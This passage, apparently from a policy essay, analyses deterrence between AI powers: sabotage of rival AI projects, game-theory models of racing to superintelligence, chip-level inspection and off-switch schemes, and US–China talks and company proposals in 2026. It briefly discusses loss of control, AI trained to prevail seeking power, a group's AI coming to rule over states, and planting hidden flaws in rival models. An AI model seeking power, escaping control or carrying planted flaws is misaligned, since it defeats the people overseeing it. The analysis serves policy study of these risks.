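A recursion would probably be easier to see than a single training run. Thousands of AIs doing research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, and Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A state could therefore watch the largest sites and be fairly confident that nobody was running a very large recursion elsewhere. But it could not be sure whether a large site was running one, because the same chips can be used to serve ordinary customers.

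A rival also cannot judge how advanced a company's AI is by its released products. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was a marked advance on the company's best public one. The public learned where the August model stood on these charts about four months later, and only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

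Even with access to a company, rivals may be unable to judge its progress in AI. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to put it together. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of the published version, because it might have helped competitors. A spy might steal that evidence, but would then face the same uncertainty about how to interpret it.

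### Wrong alarms and missed ones

Arnold describes two ways poor information could cause a disaster. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the service. Or the United States might miss a new model design and fail to act until China was too far ahead.

False alarms would be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their job. Suppose they watch 100 large AI projects, of which five are real bids for superintelligence. They recognise nine in ten of the real ones and wrongly suspect one in ten of the others. On average they would raise 14 alarms, and only four or five of those would be correct. A government that acted on every alarm would sabotage about two harmless projects for each dangerous one. If it demanded stronger evidence, it would sabotage fewer harmless projects but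 miss more dangerous ones.

A false nuclear alarm like the one Petrov faced ends within minutes, but suspicion about an AI project could last for years because no single observation would disprove it.

Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Schelling's burglar and householder face the same problem, and each can save his life by shooting first. The comparison is weaker for AI projects, because a state that wrecks a rival's data centre does not protect its own from the rival's hackers and missiles. The spiral would become more dangerous if the rival's AI project were its best means of sabotage, since destroying the project first would then bring some protection.

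Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. If states believe that a rival's superintelligence could destroy them, poor information will frighten them whether or not a sabotage doctrine exists. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger would vanish if governments rejected MAIM. But a doctrine can add to the danger if it leads governments to prepare attacks they would not otherwise have considered and to treat their rivals' preparations as normal.

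### The circular demand for inspections

Inspections could correct many of these errors, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to punish anyone who crosses a line only if it can see the crossing, and it needs the inspections to do that.

The one way out he sees is to threaten something easier to observe, such as harmless AI projects or property unrelated to AI. States would resist that as blackmail, and those making the threats could not fully trust information they had extracted by force.

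Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can begin with spying and sabotage by individual states and develop into verification, because governments will not build inspection systems without a strong reason. The history of nuclear arms control suggests this is possible. The superpowers' 1972 agreements relied on satellites to count missile launchers, and the two sides accepted extensive on-site inspections only in 1987. Partial information was enough to begin with, so the problem Abecassis describes is not completely circular.

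But the early agreements worked because launchers were large and easy to count, and their number was a good measure of the nuclear threat. A limit on data centres would work in the same way at first, but would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years. Arms control also took fifteen years to move from satellite monitoring to on-site inspections, which is longer than most AI companies expect to need to build superintelligence.

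Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, either of which governments could monitor. He wants to forestall advanced AI altogether, and acknowledges that this earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja do not rule out earlier lines, and say inspections could help enforce them if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

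More detailed inspection is at least conceivable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report how much AI research the AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check these figures. A treaty inspector would want much the same information. But a Chinese official would hardly trust evaluators invited by an American company, and the company would worry that Chinese inspectors would take its secrets home. Arnold raises the same problem about spies, who can steal a project's methods while checking its progress.

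### Whether sabotage would be enough

A year after writing the RAND critique with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Defenders of MAIM can reply that neither country would need to hit hundreds if most of the computing power is in a few enormous data centres. Kaplan's figures weaken that reply, because a company that lost its largest site might still train a leading model at a smaller one.

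Milder methods have limits too. Developers watch training runs closely, and Abecassis expects them to notice interference and go back to the last good copy. A computer worm built to damage hardware would have to work on different machines run by different companies, and someone could stop it by switching off the power. He has watched exercises about superintelligence in which teams represented the United States and China. The teams often sabotaged each other, but in the games he had seen, even missile strikes only slowed AI development on both sides. He concedes that this is a small sample, and the results also depend on what the games' designers assumed.

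Sabotage may be worth threatening even if it would not halt a project. If China is three months behind the United States and can delay American research by six months, it can erase the American lead. Delaney adds that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to trust them with military tasks. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft of a model as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might also provoke less anger than other forms of sabotage because it destroys nothing.

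These methods are useful against a rival that seeks a monopoly but much less useful against loss of control. If one country steals a model that nobody can control, the model is dangerous in two countries instead of one. Delays help only if someone uses the time to make AI safer.

Whether a rival could stop a recursion also depends on the recursion's speed. Abecassis notes that some people think it could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. If a government needed two months to become convinced that a recursion had begun, and then allowed six weeks each for covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes, it would need a little over six months in all. It would have time to repeat some steps if the recursion took two years, but a three-month recursion would be over before the cyberattacks began. DeepMind's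 report of steady progress supports the longer estimates, but the agents' share of the work at OpenAI changed a great deal in a single summer.

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it requires both sides to keep a first strike ready. He recommends instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry.

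His alternative depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly becomes helpless. The evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with that. But if he is wrong, rivals could stop a hardened project only through a larger war.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could deter sabotage of its AI projects. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on American data centres would have to weigh the risk of future American domination against the risk of nuclear war that week, and might well decide to wait. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation and keeping the state of its AI research secret.

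An attacker could try to avoid retaliation by staying anonymous, and Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make it easier to imitate another country's methods. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot compete in AI, so the United States might blame China for a Russian attack.

Delaney has tried to estimate the probability that the whole argument holds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent.

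Delaney's estimates also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, so MAIM would produce about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. These numbers are guesses, and he notes that they affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response. If all three estimates were 80 percent, the chance of success would rise to 51 percent and the chance of a confrontation would fall to 13 percent.

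Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that giving up a project is about as bad for a government as losing it. They also saw a reason for a government to hurry, since a state that finished before its rivals struck might be able to prevent them from striking at all. They feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Abecassis accepts that leaders often dislike gambling even when the odds favour it, and might give up a project that they thought would probably end in an expensive failure. But he also expects some governments to let private companies race ahead, because they fear that they would lose the lead by interfering.

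For the threat to work, leaders must also think that superintelligence is near and decisive. In early 2026, Mazarr saw little sign of this in Washington or Beijing. In his account, U.S. officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay there, while most experts in Beijing seemed to regard AI as a gradual competition in which putting it to use mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clearer. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

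Burdette and Demelash, whose work RAND published, have examined what might happen if attitudes did change. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they built a framework of the pressures that lead states to attack a rising rival and applied it to AI that could match or exceed human abilities. In a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on such AI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

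That is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the trailing state to threaten the leading one. One explanation is that a state that already has the AI knows what it could lose and may have better weapons to defend it with. A trailing state would have to attack a stronger power based on a forecast.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, inferred from this research that people who explain AI to governments may be making war more likely, because the odds of an attack depend heavily on how powerful leaders believe AI will become. Supporters of MAIM cannot avoid this risk by keeping quiet, because a leader who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build it, or to expect anyone to sabotage his own.

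## Whether a standoff between AI powers could last without a common authority

Even without the threat of sabotage, fear of losing control of a superintelligence might slow an AI race, much as fear of retaliation prevents a nuclear attack.

The finance scholar David Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a standoff between AI powers would not last without a common authority. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, and expects whoever builds it first to dominate everyone else. A government that considers only its own project may well decide that finishing it is too dangerous. But if a rival is going to finish anyway, stopping doesn't make the government any safer, because the rival's AI could escape too.

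### Why a shared disaster might not deter

Tan compares the AI race with a nuclear first strike. Suppose a government is considering an attack that has a chance π of disarming its enemy. If the attack works, the government gains V. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. Attacking also means losing I, whether or not it works. On average, attacking is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, while waiting is worth zero because the peace continues. The government gains by attacking only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

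If I is 1 and D is 100, an attack with a 10 percent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 910. With a 90 percent chance, the prize has to be worth only more than about 12. Second-strike forces deter attacks by keeping the chance of success low.

In the AI race, π is the chance that the new AI does what its makers want. If it does, the government that built it wins V and the rival gets nothing. Otherwise, both suffer D. Building the AI is again worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, but waiting is now worth −(1 − π)D instead of zero, because the rival builds the AI and the government that waits faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of winning V. The expected damage is the same either way, so it drops out of the comparison, and the government gains by building whenever V is greater than I/π.

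| Chance of success (π) | Prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to justify building the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 1.1 |

Making the disaster ten times worse would raise the nuclear figures roughly tenfold and leave the AI figures unchanged. At a 10 percent chance of success, building the AI is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 910, but a government that expects its rival to build one will go ahead for any prize above 10. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", which widens as the disaster gets worse.

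Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a government thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. By building first, it would expect to cut the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, a gain of 10 units for a loss of only 1. It would go ahead even if the AI had no other benefit. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by several AI company leaders. A government that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to hold back, but few governments think that of their rivals.

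Tan also doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race, because it would only persuade governments that D is larger.

### What the result depends on

Much of the contrast with nuclear weapons comes from what Tan assumes about the rival. He assumes that the rival will not launch a nuclear attack if the government waits, but that it will build the AI, with the same chance of success. If each side would hold back as long as the other did, waiting would be worth zero in the AI race too, and the prize would again have to exceed 910 or 12. Nor would a government value waiting at zero if it were convinced that a nuclear attack was coming. Schelling's householder may shoot a burglar who only wanted to leave for the same reason.

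Nuclear deterrence still differs from the AI race, because a second-strike force gives each government good reason to believe that the other will wait. The AI race has no such safeguard unless the threat of sabotage can provide one.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), examines how two countries, before either has committed itself, choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Whichever builds AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a benefit B, normally smaller. If either country accelerates, the extra risk reduces both countries' payoffs by c. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x.

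Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. If both countries show restraint, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 84 − c, so it gains only if c is less than 24. In general, mutual restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B).

But if the rival is already accelerating, restraint is worth 36 − c and acceleration is worth 60 − c, so the country should accelerate however large c is. The shared cost c cancels, as it does in Tan's model, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

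Most governments would be unsure whether their rival is accelerating. In the example, if c is 48, a country should accelerate once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be doing so. If c is 240, it should hold back unless it is at least 90 percent sure that its rival is accelerating. A worse disaster therefore encourages restraint by making it reasonable to tolerate more suspicion, except when a government is certain that its rival is accelerating.

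The evidence that governments are racing is mixed. In 2025 the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in *Against racing to AGI* that they were not. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models. They also warned that a country that starts racing because it expects its rival to may cause the rival to do so. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues, including both philosophers, still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but they quoted President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

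Tan's other main assumption is that the loser gets nothing. In his model, no prize would justify building first if the rival were guaranteed half the benefits. Smaller shares help little. At a 90 percent chance of success, giving the rival a quarter of the benefits raises the prize needed to justify building first only from 1.1 to 2.2. The rival's share would have to reach about 48 percent before the government waited as long as the two countries' joint interest required.

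If Fearon is right that a nuclear state could keep its independence after losing the race, a government that cares mainly about survival might regard that independence as a large share of what is at stake. Tan proposes a treaty to divide the gains, but a country with superintelligence could refuse to share them, and nobody could force it to. He also suggests that a regulator could require an AI's builder to deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it deployed the AI without a safety certificate, but no such regulator exists for great powers.

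Other writers have calculated how likely disaster must be for restraint to make sense. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, finds that a 10 percent chance is enough if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concludes that as existential risks accumulate, they could create conditions for cooperation.

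A standoff can last only if each government is confident that the other is holding back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants to race unless it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues conclude that governments can cooperate only if each can verify what the other is doing.

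### How long the threat of sabotage could last

Sabotage might hold back a race while governments worked on verification, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this kind of deterrence to be temporary. Sabotaging one site does not stop algorithms and chips from improving elsewhere, and dangerous projects will eventually not need huge data centres. If improvements cut the power needed by a factor of four each year, a project that needs a 1,000-megawatt data centre today would need only a 10-megawatt one in a little over three years.

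The most capable projects would still benefit from more computing power, so sabotage could keep slowing the leaders. But keeping everyone below a fixed level of danger would become steadily harder. Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem because it works even after a rival has the weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider whether a long standoff would make the AI itself safer or more dangerous, and they leave the question open. Governments would have more time to make it safe, but they would also want AI that could prevail over an adversary, and training for that might encourage it to seek power.

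*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the standoff as "not meant to persist for decades". Besides inspections, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest joint off-switches, which would let several states shut down a project together. As AI made everyone richer and relations improved, states could begin a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits.

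Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang illustrate a low tolerance for risk with an example from the Manhattan Project. Some scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. They want governments to stay near that figure. A 10 percent risk would be more than 30,000 times as high.

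This plan deals with both assumptions behind Tan's result, since states would know what their rivals were doing and would share the prize. But Tan warns that verification works best while everyone is far from building AGI. Near the end, a government may learn from accurate information that its rival is about to finish, and may then launch an unsafe AI of its own in self-defence. States would therefore have to agree on how to share the benefits long before anyone was close.

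*Superintelligence Strategy* also says little about who would supervise the recursion. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because a treaty without verification would be toothless. It mentions an international consortium, which it compares to the Baruch Plan, in only one sentence and says the idea has attracted less interest from policymakers. The ending it proposes would need verification as strict as a moratorium's and some of a consortium's joint management.

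### Whether inspection would amount to a world authority

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed description of what inspectors might need. Under this proposal, each advanced AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could report on the chip's work or restrict it. An international body would approve the design and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Each major bloc would have its own staff at the factories at all times, and national intelligence agencies would keep searching for secret sites.

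Inspectors would also examine a random sample of the finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one tampered device if 1,000 had been tampered with, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 had. Sampling would therefore be more likely to expose a secret training programme, which would need many devices, than a thief trying to extract a model, who might need only one.

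Such inspections would be much more intrusive than photographing missile silos from space, but they would not amount to a world state. The inspectors would be unarmed and could not compel anyone to obey. If a government threw them out, other governments would have to decide how to respond, as they have had to since Iran shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put their approach in the same class as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and treat the Baruch Plan as an example of too much control.

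Aarne and Petrie also describe arrangements that would enforce the rules more directly. The table compares these arrangements by who could stop a violation and who would hold the most advanced AI.

| Arrangement | Who finds a violation | Who stops it | Who holds the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | National spies | Any rival able to attack | Separate countries |
| Inspection agreement | International inspectors and national spies | The other governments | Separate countries |
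| Mutual off-switches | Inspectors and spies | Any bloc with a switch | Separate countries |
| Rules built into the chips | The chips, with inspectors to detect tampering | The chips | Separate countries |
| Single international project | The project's members | The project's governing body | The international body |

Off-switches would change the standoff less than they might seem to. In one version, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI hardware by withholding an operating licence. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive variant of MAIM. They expect the switches to be useful mainly in bargaining, since a country that was behind could use the threat of a shutdown to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. But a country whose banks and army depended on AI would give its rivals a powerful weapon by accepting the switches. If using a switch first also crippled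 the other side's ability to respond, governments would again have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Rules built into the chips come closer to law. A chip might refuse to train a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests. Every major power would have to approve a change to the rules. Each update would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip would then lock unless it had received a new update or an extension. No government could cancel the rules overnight. But a government that secretly found a way around the rules could refuse to approve a repair, leaving every other government bound by them. For this reason among others, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on inspection alone would probably be more stable, because the others could abandon it as soon as they caught someone cheating.

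States could therefore verify an AI standoff without creating a world state, but they would have to trust one another and admit foreigners to their laboratories. Waltz's solution required neither, which was one of the main attractions of nuclear deterrence. Inspections would also raise the questions over which the Baruch Plan failed, including who would staff the agency and which country would open its facilities first.

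The end of the standoff would bring states closer still to a common authority. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, a group of states that built one together would have close to a monopoly on major weapons. They would have to decide who could give the AI orders and what would happen when they disagreed, so deterrence would only have postponed the question of how to govern the world. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the group lost control of the AI, it might itself come to rule over states.

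### A shared project or divided power

Some people would rather create the common body earlier, as a consortium in which the leading AI states move their most advanced work into one project and share the results. Its members would have no rival laboratory to beat, and each would be sure of a share, which Tan's model suggests is the best way to stop a race. Inspection would be easier inside the project because the members would already be entitled to see the work, but they would still have to check that nobody was running a secret project elsewhere.

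Aarne and Petrie think a shared project would be politically difficult to agree on at present, though something close to it could grow out of technology sharing or mutual vetoes. The leading country would give up the most by joining. Members would also have to prevent whoever ran the project from using the AI against them, and leaving would not protect them if they no longer had AI of their own.

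Daniel Deudney, who proposed the nuclear union, has also written about this danger. Rendall and colleagues cite his 2024 essay with Devanshu Singh, *Bounding Superpowers*, among works on whether the first to build superintelligence could take over the world. The essay approaches the control of superintelligence through republican constitutionalism, the tradition of dividing power so that its holders can restrain one another. His nuclear union, whose members would keep the means to rebuild their weapons, belongs to the same tradition.

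A similar union for AI might require several members to approve any major training run, place the computers in different countries, and let each member keep enough chips and expertise to resume its own work. No single official or government could then take control of everything. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when a member leaves. In Deudney's union, a country that secretly rebuilt its bombs a few weeks before the others would still face retaliation once they had rebuilt theirs. If an intelligence recursion were fast enough, the others might be unable to make up a lead of a few weeks in AI. An AI union would therefore have to detect a violation much sooner, or keep its members so far from superintelligence that a few weeks did not matter.

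### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles the hot line that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It might keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it does not limit what either country can build.

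Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

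These meetings suggest that both governments now recognise a shared danger, which Abraham and colleagues' model requires for restraint. The model also requires assurance, and the meetings provide much less of that. Neither government had announced inspections or a limit on training, so each still had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was holding back.

The companies' proposals are more specific, but they are still only proposals. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.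 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The suggested measure for the limits was pretraining loss, Pachocki's disputed metric.

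People trapped in a race they cannot leave on their own would ask for rules that bind everyone, so these appeals do not prove that Tan is wrong and that fear of disaster slows a race. A company or government that held back for months while a close rival was free to continue would be better evidence.

If China is three months behind the United States, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use up most or all of the American lead. An American law could impose the wait on every American company but not on Chinese ones. The United States would have to accept the loss of its lead, or persuade China to adopt the same rule and find a way to check compliance.
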